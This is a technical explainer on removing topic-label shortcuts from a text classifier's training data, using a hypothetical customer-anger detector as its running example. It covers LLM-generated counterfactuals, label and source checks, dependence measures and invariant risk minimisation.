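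Masking reduced the average only to 4.41, probably because ten words don't cover a whole concept. The masked colour words included "taupe" and "champagne" but not "black" or "brown".

The results for a larger model, Llama 2 7B, are less favourable to generation. Averaged over ten concepts, Bias@C was 4.19 on the original data, 3.91 with discarding, 2.90 with generation and 2.98 with masking, so masking did almost as well. For music, generation raised the bias from 5.35 to 8.01, while masking cut it to 2.68. Generation also failed on a question-answering dataset with only 2,393 training examples, where DistilBERT's score for questions about countries went from −1.22 to 2.45 with generation and 4.84 with discarding. Generation had the lowest average bias on the reviews with both models, but the company can't assume it will help with any particular topic.

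### Changing the label and keeping the topic

The oldest automatic methods for generating these texts replaced single words. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". The word "free" is common in negative book reviews, so a classifier learns to associate it with the negative label. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" makes the sentence positive, so across the two sentences "free" appears once with each label.

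Their program chose which words to replace by looking for nearly identical sentences with opposite labels, and took the replacements from a dictionary of antonyms. They tested the result on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. Ordinary classifiers were 10 to 37 points less accurate on these than on the originals, and training on the generated examples raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points. But antonyms wouldn't help with "nobody can be bothered to reply", because no single word in it expresses the anger.

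Language models can rewrite the whole phrase. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* applied them to natural language inference, where the second of two sentences can follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. In the training data, whenever the second sentence contained "nobody is", it contradicted the first. GPT-5 mini therefore changed the correct answer by editing only the first sentence. For instance, moving two boys and their trampoline indoors in the first sentence makes the second, "The boys are outside", false.

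GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked that the edit was small, the sentence was natural and the new label was correct, and both had to approve. Because GPT-5 mini had also made the edits, the only independent checks were Gemini and some manual validation.

The main measure was how often a classifier labeled both the original and the edited version of a text correctly. Training on the edited pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples, raised this from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary test examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4% with this mix, and to 84.1% when the ordinary examples were left out of training. The test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, so some of the improvement may come from learning how GPT-5 mini edits sentences.

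The method also left some cells empty. It swapped "follows" and "contradicts" and turned "neither" into one of those two, but it never created a new "neither". Afterwards, "nobody is" appeared with "contradicts" half the time and "follows" the other half. The study treats this as chance level, but a classifier can still use the phrase to rule out "neither", the third label. A classifier that saw only the second sentence got 49.3% on the new test set, compared with 41.7% for always guessing one of the two most common labels. Setting a quota for every cell would have revealed the missing "neither" examples.

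Small edits can also be too similar to one another. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) found that this lack of diversity limits how much counterfactual examples help. If the company always made messages calm by deleting insults, its classifier would learn about insults but might overlook sarcasm.

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *COBA*, try to get more variety by rebuilding the text. Their method has four steps:

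1. Five classifiers each pick out the words that most influence their prediction. Words that a majority choose count as essential to the label, and the rest as possible shortcuts.
2. GPT-4o mini breaks the text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object.
3. It changes the statements that contain essential words so that the label changes, and keeps those that contain possible shortcuts. The program shuffles the other statements and drops a few.
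4. GPT-4o mini writes a new text from the result.

If the company trained five classifiers on the same 1,000 messages, they would probably all rely on "invoice". The vote in the first step would then count the word as essential, and the rewrite could change the topic along with the anger. CoBA lets developers add known shortcuts by hand, and the company would need to add its topic words.

On film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, BERT got 52.3% with ordinary training and 87.2% with CoBA. An older method that fills in blanked-out words, AutoCAD, reached 86.1%, so the more elaborate rewriting added little there. Jin and colleagues also trained on long film reviews and tested on other sources. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

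| Training data | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 63.2 | 61.2 |
| With AutoCAD | 80.1 | 73.6 |
| With AugGPT | 83.0 | 71.6 |
| With CoBA | 83.2 | 74.0 |

AugGPT only paraphrases texts, without changing their labels, yet it almost matched CoBA on the short film reviews. Much of the benefit there may come from more varied wording. On Yelp, the methods that changed labels did better. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't extensively evaluate how accurately the model took the texts apart and rebuilt them, so their results don't show how many of the new labels were wrong.

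### Making length, tone and format independent of the label

Generated texts can introduce correlations of their own. If a model writes long angry messages and short calm ones, the classifier can use length.

McKenzie and colleagues designed their dataset to avoid spurious correlations. They wanted to train probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of a larger language model, to detect high-stakes conversations. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same general subject and the same kinds of people. It then wrote a message for each situation. The two messages in a pair had to match in tone, length, language and style, and be as similar as the situations allowed.

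The messages ranged from about 20 to 200 words, were in English, French, German or Hindi, and had a casual, polite, angry or vulnerable tone. Their styles included questions, third-person statements and prompts to a language model. Of the 8,000 messages, 4,862 were in English and only 1,037 were long. This imbalance isn't a problem in itself. For example, a classifier can't predict the label from length alone as long as every length has the same mix of labels.

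However, filtering can disturb that mix. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed messages with middling scores or low-confidence ratings. If angry messages about trivial matters often got middling scores, removing them would make an angry tone a sign of high stakes. The company should recount its combinations of form and label after every filter.

To test whether form affected the probe, McKenzie and colleagues trained it on one variant, such as a single language or length, and scored it on the others. They found no significant effect on accuracy for any of the four factors. The company could usefully run the same kind of test by training on short messages and scoring on long ones. However, the test covers only the variations someone thought to include, and GPT-4o generated all the texts in the study.

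Vocabulary proved harder to control. The researchers removed messages containing the words that best predicted the label, but their probe still classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes. Deleting "emergency" changed the classification. A classifier that only counted words scored 88.9% on the training data, and its strongest predictors of low stakes included "minor" and "whiskers".

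The paired situations may have contributed to this. Both situations in one pair were about the environment, but the high-stakes one involved a chemical plant polluting the sea and the low-stakes one involved a school compost bin. A narrower topic can therefore still predict the label. The company could avoid this by using the same event for both labels, for example by writing one angry and one calm message about the same double charge.

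To vary the form of the messages, the company could combine four lengths, three formats (email, chat and web form) and five manners of writing. That makes 60 combinations, so a quota of 300 allows five messages for each. The company should use the same combinations for angry delivery messages and calm billing messages. It can't copy McKenzie and colleagues' list of tones, because an angry tone is the label, but "formal", "chatty", "abrupt", "polite" and "rambling" would work. Polite angry messages and abrupt calm ones are especially useful because they train the classifier to distinguish rudeness from anger. The proportions should match those of the real messages, though this won't remove every trace of generation.

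### Checking the label without using the shortcut

*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Karri and Mallireddy, 2025) describes an unusually full set of checks on generated sentences. GPT-4 rewrites a sentence to change an attribute, such as gender, while keeping the label. A program then rejects badly formed sentences, near-duplicates and anything that a toxicity or stereotype detector flags. The sentence must also express the new attribute in its words and keep the words that determine its label. If it fails either of these two tests, it can still pass if a classifier detects that attribute or label with at least 75% confidence. People review about 5% of the sentences that pass.

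The confidence check on the label could ruin the company's dataset if the classifier had learned from the original messages. Suppose wording is right 90% of the time, independently of topic. For a delivery message with angry wording, the odds of anger are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.25$$

or a probability of 69%. That is below the threshold, so the check would reject every angry delivery message. It would reject every calm billing message for the same reason, while angry billing messages would pass with 97%. The checker would throw out exactly the messages the company needs. A general language model that has never seen the company's labels is a safer judge.

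This problem didn't arise in Karri and Mallireddy's experiment, where the label was whether a sentence mentioned cash and a keyword could settle it. They compared the classifier's accuracy on sentences about men and women:

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 7.2 points |
| With pronouns and names swapped | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| With LGSA | 99.1% | 1.9 points |

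LGSA had the best accuracy, but a simple swap closed more of the gap. The paper also describes the test data inconsistently. In one passage, the researchers fix the test set before augmentation, but in another they split each of the three datasets separately, which would mean that the classifiers were tested on different sentences. The task was also very easy, so these results are weak evidence that the checks improve a classifier.

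A 5% review would also be too small for the company. It would cover 30 of the 600 new messages, and even if all 30 were correct, the true error rate could be almost 10%. If the company reviewed 100 messages and all were correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3%.

### Cells that hardly exist

Some combinations of topic and label are rare because of the data collection method, and others because they make little sense. Two of Karri and Mallireddy's examples show what can happen when a model has to write texts for the second kind.

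In one example, bridesmaids help a woman zip up her wedding dress. Swapping the gendered words gives groomsmen helping a man zip up his wedding dress, which is possible but odd. GPT-4 instead had the groomsmen help him fasten his tie, which sounds natural but describes a different event.

In the other example, an obstetrician tells a pregnant woman to avoid heavy lifting. A simple swap makes the patient a man. GPT-4's version drops the doctor's gender and keeps the patient a woman, so it reads well. A check for quality alone would pass it, but the cell would still be one text short because the patient's gender hasn't changed.

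Karri and Mallireddy offer these as illustrations and don't measure how forced texts affect a classifier, but such texts could mislead it. Suppose the company adds a third topic, thank-you notes, with 150 calm messages and five angry ones, all sarcastic. To balance the labels, a model would have to write 145 more sarcastic thank-you notes. The classifier would then learn that half of all thank-you notes are angry. Here the topic is real evidence about the label, so the company should leave thank-you notes out of the balancing.

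A combination can also be unusual but real, such as a calm message about a lost wedding ring. A low pass rate is a warning sign. If nine out of ten attempts fail the checks, the company should read the texts that passed before generating more, since the checks may simply have missed their flaws.

A team can also stop generating texts before filling the quota and correct the remaining imbalance with weights. If a dataset has 200 angry messages about lost valuables and only 40 convincing calm ones, weighting each angry message by 0.6 and each calm one by 3 would balance the topic without adding 160 unrealistic calm messages.

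## Measuring the dependence that remains after balancing

Once the company has added 300 calm billing messages and 300 angry delivery messages, every cell holds 400 messages. Mutual information and Cramér's V are both zero, and the topic floor is 50%. But the table relies on the recorded labels, has only two broad topics, and doesn't distinguish generated messages from real ones. Topic can still carry information about the label in ways the table doesn't show. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues' classifiers kept some of their bias after topics were added to the training texts.

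### Generated texts with the wrong label

Suppose a fifth of the generated messages express their topic's usual label instead of the one they were assigned. Then 60 of the 300 billing messages labeled calm are angry, and 60 of the 300 delivery messages labeled angry are calm.

| | Recorded angry | Recorded calm | Really angry | Really calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 400 | 400 | 460 | 340 |
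| Delivery | 400 | 400 | 340 | 460 |

The recorded labels show no dependence between topic and label, but 120 of the 1,600 (7.5%) are wrong. With the true labels, 57.5% of billing messages and 42.5% of delivery messages are angry, so Cramér's V is 0.15 and mutual information is 0.016 bits.

That is far less dependence than the original 0.6 and 0.278 bits, but the remaining label errors favour "calm" for billing messages and "angry" for delivery messages. Of the billing messages that really are angry, 13% are labelled "calm", while every angry delivery message is labelled correctly. Similarly, 13% of the calm delivery messages are labelled "angry", but none of the calm billing messages are. Even a classifier that recognised anger perfectly could predict the recorded labels better by leaning towards "angry" for deliveries, which is the reverse of the original shortcut. This would mostly affect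 ambiguous messages, because the labels still match the tone at least 87% of the time.

A failure rate of one in five is realistic for unfiltered texts. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators checked 385 pieces of machine-written misinformation. By majority vote, 79.2% matched the requested type of misinformation, and 75.8% kept the intended false claim. The annotators often disagreed, and those types are harder to tell apart than anger and calm, so the company may have a lower rate.

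### Source as a shortcut

Splitting the balanced table by source, meaning whether a message is original or generated, shows a bigger problem:

| | Angry | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Billing, original | 400 | 100 |
| Billing, generated | 0 | 300 |
| Delivery, original | 100 | 400 |
| Delivery, generated | 300 | 0 |

A rule that picks the most common label in each row is right for 1,400 of the 1,600 messages, or 87.5%. Topic and source together carry 0.549 bits of information about the label, almost twice as much as topic did before balancing. Neither topic nor source alone helps predict the label, because half of the messages in each topic and half of those from each source are angry. Similarly, in Schwartz and Stanovsky's four short reviews, each word was balanced across the labels, but pairs of words determined the label.

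The company only wants to classify messages from real customers. On those messages, the rule is the same as the old topic rule, so it would be right 80% of the time before the swap and 20% after it. Testing on a random part of the balanced data would hide this, because the rule would score about 87.5% there.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that this kind of dependence is unavoidable when developers only add synthetic data. They work with images, such as landbirds photographed mostly on land and waterbirds mostly on water. However many synthetic images developers add, background and source (real or synthetic) together still predict the bird, because the bird still depends on the background among the original images. The theorem does not apply if developers discard or reweight originals.

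### Can a classifier tell which texts are generated?

The shortcut works only if the text reveals its source, as long texts often do. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a document. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Rewritten customer messages are closer to the study's texts in which an AI had written or edited a person's ideas. Six leading models recognised 77% to 81% of those.

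The documents in that study averaged 751 words, and shorter machine-written messages are much harder to detect. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three ready-made detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words). With thresholds set to flag about 5% of human texts, the best detector caught 10.5% of machine-written passages at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200.

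Those low figures offer the company little reassurance, because a ready-made detector has to work on any text, whereas the company's classifier would train on 600 messages from the same generator and could learn that generator's patterns. Paraphrasing doesn't fully remove such patterns. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of eight language models had written a response. Accuracy was 81% on the raw text and 56% after full paraphrasing and the removal of formatting, capital letters and punctuation, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

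Classifiers do use such traces when the traces help predict the label. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained fake-news detectors on real and fake articles written by people and fake articles written by ChatGPT, with no machine-written real news. On celebrity news, RoBERTa-Large correctly classified 99.9% of the machine-written fake articles but only 24% of real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. When the researchers added paraphrased real news to the training data, accuracy on the paraphrased real articles rose to 91%, and accuracy on fake news written by people rose from 78% to 84%.

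The same thing happens with medical images. Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Simplicity*, trained a network to distinguish two views of the heart in ultrasound images. When all the training images of one view were real and all those of the other were synthetic, the network misclassified almost all images with the reverse pairing. When about half the training images of each view were synthetic, the network had similar accuracy on real and synthetic images.

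In both of those studies, source alone predicted the label. The company's classifier would have to combine source with topic, which is harder to learn. Qraitem and colleagues tested that case with images of birds and dogs. When they added synthetic images only to the small cells, accuracy on real images in the worst cell was 59.5%. It was 72.6% when they trained first on balanced synthetic images and then on real ones, so that no stage of training mixed the two sources.

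### When a second real dataset creates the correlation

A model can use the source of an example as a shortcut even when none of the data is generated. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. They started with one dataset, added a second, and measured accuracy separately for diseased and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals. The extra data should have helped, since the test images came from the same two hospitals, but the lowest of the four accuracies fell in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%).

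This probably happened because diseases were more common in some datasets than in others. For instance, 6.8% of the images in one dataset showed pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in another, so combining the two made the hospital a clue to the disease. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the cells where guessing from the hospital gives the right answer and fell in the cells where it gives the wrong one. A simple classifier could also identify the hospitals almost perfectly from the internal representations of networks trained only to detect disease, even when those networks had never seen images from those hospitals.

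Compton and colleagues then discarded images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This improved the worst cell in 45 of the 47 cases, but beat training on the first hospital alone in only 33 of those. In the 61 comparisons where the second dataset had not hurt, balancing made results worse 26 times, probably because it discarded data.

They also point to a limit that more data wouldn't fix. Balancing makes the label independent of the shortcut in the dataset as a whole, but the two can still be related among inputs that look alike. For example, "Another one came today!" is probably angry if it's about an invoice and happy if it's about a parcel. The text doesn't show which topic it's about, so the best guess depends on how many customers are writing about each. Feder and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof that balanced data is a good target by assuming that the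 text always reveals the features that matter.

### Giving every cell the same mix of sources

The company can remove the dependence on source by putting 100 original and 300 generated messages in every cell, which keeps the cell size at 400. Topic and source together then carry no information about the label, so the best rule based on them is right 50% of the time.

To do this, the company has to discard 600 of its 1,000 original messages and generate 1,200 new ones instead of 600. Three quarters of the training data is then machine-written, including most of the angry billing messages, even though the company already had plenty of those.

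The discarded messages can still be used as sources for new ones. A language model could rewrite each of the 300 surplus angry billing messages twice, once about a different billing problem and once about a parcel. It could also rewrite each of the 300 surplus calm delivery messages twice, once about a different delivery problem and once about billing. Every cell would then gain 300 generated messages, all based on something a customer wrote.

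Reweighting lets the company keep all 1,000 originals. With the earlier weights of 0.625 and 2.5, they count as 250 messages in each cell, so adding 300 generated messages to each cell keeps source and label independent. The originals have an effective sample size of 640 instead of 400, but reweighting depends more on stopping training early.

Another option is the two-stage training that Qraitem and colleagues used. Its last stage uses the original, unbalanced data, so the classifier can relearn the topic shortcut. In their experiments, correcting for the imbalance in that stage raised accuracy in the worst cell by about three points. The company could make this correction with the same weights.

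### Narrower topics inside a balanced one

Anger can also depend on narrower topics within billing. Suppose the original billing messages are about either double charges or invoice copies. When the company asks for 300 calm billing messages, the language model mostly writes about invoice copies, because they are easy to write about calmly.

| | Original, angry | Original, calm | Generated, calm | Share angry after balancing |
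|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double charges | 320 | 20 | 60 | 80% |
| Invoice copies | 80 | 80 | 240 | 20% |
| All billing | 400 | 100 | 300 | 50% |

Billing as a whole is balanced, but a classifier can still learn to predict anger from double charges and calm from invoice copies. If lost parcels and delivery slots follow the same pattern, the four narrow topics predict the label correctly 80% of the time and carry 0.278 bits of information about it, as much as billing and delivery did before balancing. The chemical plant and the compost bin in McKenzie and colleagues' data were a similar case.

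The company could have avoided this with the same number of messages. If it had asked for all 300 calm messages to be about double charges, it would have had 320 angry and 320 calm messages about double charges, and 80 of each about invoice copies. Setting quotas by narrow topic can therefore balance the data without extra messages, as long as the company knows the narrow topics in advance and the messages it asks for are believable.

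### Relabelling a sample

The company should check the labels first, because most of the other checks rely on them. As in the topic audit, two people should annotate a random sample blind, this time for both topic and label. The sample should mix generated and original messages, and the annotators should not be told which are which.

If a share f of the generated messages in both cells has the wrong label, the true V is 0.75f. Suppose the two people check 200 generated messages and find 40 failures. The real failure rate is then probably between 15% and 26%, which puts V between 0.11 and 0.20. At a 20% failure rate, 120 of the 600 generated messages have the wrong label, and removing them all requires checking every generated message and replacing the ones that fail.

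A language model could do that more cheaply, but its labels will also contain errors. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) compared classifiers trained on a language model's labels with classifiers trained on human labels. Dropping the model's least confident labels or combining several of its answers closed only 60% to 75% of the gap between the two. Today's models probably do better, but a model that misjudges sarcasm when writing a message may also misjudge it when checking one.

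Blind relabelling can miss errors that annotators share. If they expect billing messages to be angry, they may read anger into the ambiguous ones, and their labels will then depend on topic. Relabelling also doesn't detect the source shortcut, since a message can have the right label and still be recognisably machine-written.

### Testing for dependence on source

The next step is to measure the mutual information between topic and label separately for original and generated messages, and average the results:

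$$I(T;Y \mid S) = \sum_s P(S=s)\; I(T;Y \mid S=s)$$

Here S is the source, original or generated. Topic provides 0.278 bits of information about the label among the originals, which make up 62.5% of the data, and 1 bit among the generated messages, where topic determines the label. The weighted average is 0.625 × 0.278 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.549 bits. This average is zero in a dataset with 100 originals and 300 generated messages in every cell.

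This measure misses a direct link between source and label. If every angry message were original and every calm one generated, source would fully predict the label. Topic would then add nothing within either source, so the measure would be zero.

The company can catch that by training a classifier on only the topic and the source, then testing it on held-out messages. If no dependence remains, it should score about 50%. The classifier has to be able to combine the two features, as a decision tree or a lookup table can. A logistic regression with separate weights for topic and source would score 50% even on the flawed dataset, because neither feature predicts the label on its own, and the company would wrongly conclude that no dependence remained.

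Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, ran a similar test on 1,882 Russian texts written by people or language models. A baseline given only each text's source typically separated the human texts from the machine texts perfectly, so a detector could do well on this collection by recognising the sources. Small differences in preparation can matter too. In one of Kirichenko's tests, stripping emphasis markers left the wording unchanged but flipped a confident verdict from "machine" to "human". The company should therefore run original and generated messages through the same cleaning steps.

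Both checks depend on how well the sources are recorded. If one language model writes all the angry messages and another writes all the calm ones, the split between original and generated messages can look perfectly balanced even though the choice of model predicts the label. The company should record the model and prompt behind each message and repeat the checks using that information. Bommarito (2026) did this in *SHELF* for a large collection of machine-written documents on library subjects. In the balanced part, 15 models wrote from shared specifications, and Cramér's V between model and subject was only 0.016.

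Even a strong dependence on source does no harm if the classifier can't recognise the source from the text. To test this, the company can train a second text classifier to separate original from generated messages within a single cell, where all messages have the same topic and label. In the calm billing cell, always answering "generated" is right 75% of the time, so a much higher accuracy means the source can be recognised from the text.

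As before, all versions of the same message must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. In a pilot for SHELF, eight models each wrote a document from each of 600 specifications. Splitting the documents individually put versions of 598 specifications on both sides. A score near 75% is a good sign, but a larger classifier might still detect the difference.

### Reclustering at a finer level

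To look for narrow topics that nobody has listed, the company can run BERTopic on all 1,600 messages with smaller clusters than before and measure how strongly the label depends on the cluster. The company again needs a baseline from shuffled labels, because with 50 equal clusters of 32 messages, V would be about 0.17 even if the clusters were unrelated to anger.

Someone then has to read the clusters with the most uneven labels. A cluster about double charges needs more calm messages, but a cluster of insults should stay mostly angry. Other clusters may consist almost entirely of generated messages with similar wording. When Qraitem and colleagues plotted their networks' internal representations of images, real and synthetic images formed separate groups unless the networks had been trained on the two sources separately.

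Clustering is much better at finding subjects than style or format. On SHELF, Bommarito compared clusters from 25 methods with the known categories, scoring a perfect match as 1 and chance as 0. The best method scored 0.52 for subject, 0.09 for the form of the document and 0.07 for register, such as casual or professional. If most angry billing messages were chats and most calm ones were emails, reclustering would probably miss this pattern, so the company would have to compare the formats directly.

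### Searching for leaked words

Language models tend to repeat the words in their instructions. If the company asks for "an angry message about a delivery", the results may contain "delivery" far more often than real messages do, since customers also write "parcel", "package" or "my order". Suppose the word appears in 10% of original delivery messages and 45% of generated ones. It then occurs in 145 angry messages and 40 calm ones. The word now predicts anger even though the topic is balanced, since 78% of the delivery messages that contain it are angry.

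The 45% is the rate at which topic names appeared in the first 200 words of the newer SHELF documents. The prompts gave the models the exact topic names but described the document's form without naming it, and the name of the form appeared in only 1.4% of the documents. Some repetition is natural, since a text about birds will usually contain the word "birds". But the names of broad subjects appeared in 19.1% of SHELF documents and only 6.1% of human-written book passages.

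To find out how much the leaked words mattered, Bommarito deleted each document's own label terms and, as a control, deleted the same number of random words. Averaged over 21 models, the F1 score for predicting the subject fell from 0.798 to 0.764 without the label terms and barely changed without the random words. The company could run the same test on its anger detector by deleting topic names. If this changes the predictions much more than deleting random words does, the detector relies on those names.

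Telling the model not to use topic names as labels cut the share of documents containing them from 82.2% to 4.4% with one model and from 61.5% to 23.1% with another. But judges who didn't know which prompt had produced each document found that coverage of the assigned topics fell by 11.7 percentage points. Adding a short explanation of the topic seemed to reduce the loss to 6.5 points, though there were so few judgements that the true loss could be anywhere from zero to 13.7 points. For the company, describing a situation in the specification is probably safer than naming a topic and banning the name.

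A simple search for names also produces false alarms. Bommarito's first search flagged 15% to 20% of the documents, mostly because ordinary phrases contained a label. A stricter version looked only for names presented as labels, for example in a heading or before a colon, and flagged 2.5% of the older documents and under 0.5% of the newer ones. That version would catch a message headed "Delivery complaint" but miss natural words that appear too often. To find those words, the company should compare how often each word occurs in original and generated messages from the same cell.

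## Training with topics as environments: invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) changes the training objective instead of balancing the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that spurious correlations vary between places and times, while the real signal stays the same. In the paper's example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pastures, compared with 90% in another. The difference suggests that the pasture isn't part of what makes something a cow. Developers usually lose this clue by shuffling all their data together before training.

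IRM therefore needs training data divided into environments, each treated as a sample from its own distribution. A short calculation shows why using topics as the environments doesn't remove the correlation between topic and label, though a company that has already labelled its messages by topic might want to use them this way.

### The two objectives

An IRM classifier has two parts. A representation, Φ, turns a text into features, and a classifier, w, turns those features into a prediction. The full objective is

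$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here e is an environment, and R^e(w∘Φ) is the average loss in it. Ordinary training minimises the sum on the left, if the environments are equally large. The constraint on the right requires w to be the best classifier in every environment, given the features in Φ, where w̄ is any alternative classifier. If Φ includes the pasture, no single w can be best in both countries, because the best classifier relies on the pasture more in the second than in the first. Leaving the pasture out of Φ removes this difference, so the same w can be best in both.

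With the usual losses, the best prediction for a given feature value h is the average label of the texts that have it. The constraint therefore amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every value h that occurs in both. A value that occurs in only one environment has nothing to match, so the constraint doesn't restrict it.

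Checking the constraint exactly would mean finding the best classifier in every environment for each representation that training tries. Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\right]$$

Φ now produces the classifier's final score, which is multiplied by w, a number fixed at 1. The gradient measures how the loss in an environment would change if every score were scaled up slightly. The classifier is overconfident in that environment if the gradient is positive and underconfident if it is negative. If the gradient is zero, a small change in scale wouldn't reduce the loss. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

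### When the correlation differs between environments

The company could put both topics in each environment and vary how strongly topic predicts the label, or it could make billing one environment and delivery the other.

The company's 1,000 messages fit the first plan. The topic rule (billing means angry, delivery means calm) is right for 800 messages and wrong for 200. The company can put 350 messages that follow the rule and 150 that break it in environment A, and the rest in environment B. The rule is then right for 70% of messages in A and 90% in B.

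Pooled over both environments, the rule is right 80% of the time. The best topic-only predictor therefore gives billing messages a score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, which corresponds to an 80% chance of anger, and delivery messages a score of −1.386. (This kind of score, the logarithm of the odds, is a logit.) For a predictor with scores of s and −s, the gradient in an environment where the rule is right with probability p is

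$$s\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}-p\right)$$

The fraction is the predictor's confidence, here 0.8. The gradient is 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.7) = +0.139 in environment A and 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.139 in environment B. IRMv1 penalises the predictor because it is overconfident in A and underconfident in B.

Now suppose, as in the earlier example, that wording is right 70% of the time, and that this holds in both environments. A wording-only predictor with 70% confidence has a gradient of zero in each. With λ = 100, the totals are:

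| Predictor | Loss, both environments | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 1.00 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| Wording only | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 50% for every message | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

A predictor that uses only topic has a lower loss than one that uses wording, but adding the IRM penalty makes the wording predictor's total objective much lower. The topic-only predictor could reduce its penalty by becoming less confident, but with a penalty weight of λ = 100, its confidence would have to drop from 80% to about 50.4%, which would make it nearly useless.

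The plan depends on how the company splits its messages. With a random split, the topic rule would be right about 80% of the time in both halves, so the gradients would be close to zero and IRMv1 would do much the same as ordinary training. Splitting the messages deliberately requires a topic and a label for each one, and a company that has those can simply reweight its data. IRM is more attractive when environments already exist, such as regional offices with different complaints, and nobody has labelled the topics.

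The split must also preserve the stable relationship that IRM is supposed to find. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing data by an arbitrary variable can destroy that relationship and introduce new spurious correlations.

### When each topic is an environment

In the second plan, 80% of the messages in the billing environment are angry, compared with 20% in the delivery environment. A predictor that gives every billing message an 80% chance of anger and every delivery message a 20% chance matches these rates exactly, so both gradients are zero.

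The full IRM constraint also allows this predictor, which is the shortcut the company wants to remove. The predictor outputs 80% only for billing messages and 20% only for delivery messages, so no output value occurs in both environments.

The anger detector the company wants fares worse. Suppose sarcasm appears in 80% of angry messages and 20% of calm ones, whatever the topic. Sarcasm is four times as likely in an angry message, so it multiplies the odds of anger by four. In billing, sarcasm raises the odds from 4 to 16, a probability of 94%. In delivery, it raises them from 1/4 to 1, a probability of 50%. Without sarcasm, the probabilities are 50% in billing and 6% in delivery.

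A detector that uses only sarcasm therefore violates the full constraint, because the same feature value implies a different probability of anger in each topic. IRMv1 does not detect the violation, because the detector is 80% confident and right 80% of the time in both topics, so both gradients are zero. In billing, it is underconfident that sarcastic messages are angry and overconfident that the others are calm, and the two errors cancel out.

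The penalty would catch this if the fixed classifier could add a constant to the scores as well as multiply them. The gradients for that constant would be −0.19 in billing and +0.19 in delivery. But this change would penalise the detector that the company wants.

The table compares three predictors when each topic is an environment.

| Predictor | Loss in each topic | Full constraint | IRMv1 penalty | Loss after the swap |
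|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.50 | Satisfied | 0 | 1.33 |
| Sarcasm only | 0.50 | Violated | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sarcasm and topic | 0.37 | Satisfied | 0 | 0.93 |

The predictor that combines sarcasm with topic has the lowest training loss, so ordinary training would produce it. It also satisfies both versions of IRM, so IRM would produce it too, whatever the value of λ. The same is true for richer features. If a text reveals its topic, a classifier can give the correct probability of anger within each topic, and no other classifier would then do better in any environment.

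The topics' different base rates cause a problem for IRM, which requires one predictor that is best in every environment. In an appendix, Grunenwald and colleagues point out that when the label produces the text, as anger produces angry wording, environments with different base rates need different predictors.

### What balancing adds

After balancing, half of the messages in each topic are angry. Sarcasm raises the odds of anger from 1 to 4 in both billing and delivery, so a sarcastic message has an 80% chance of being angry in either topic. The sarcasm-only detector now satisfies the full constraint. Predicting from topic alone gives a 50% chance of anger for every message, and adding topic to sarcasm does not improve the prediction.

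Topic never varies within a topic environment, so comparing these environments shows how billing messages differ from delivery messages but gives no evidence about what happens when the rate of anger within billing changes. Balancing provides that evidence by adding calm billing messages and angry delivery messages.

Even when the base rates are equal, IRM can still discourage reliance on cues whose meaning differs by topic. Suppose "today" appears equally often in both topics, but 90% of the billing messages containing it are angry ("Another invoice today") and only 30% of the delivery messages are ("It arrived today"). A classifier that uses the pooled rate of 60% for both topics is underconfident in billing and overconfident in delivery, so IRMv1 penalises it.

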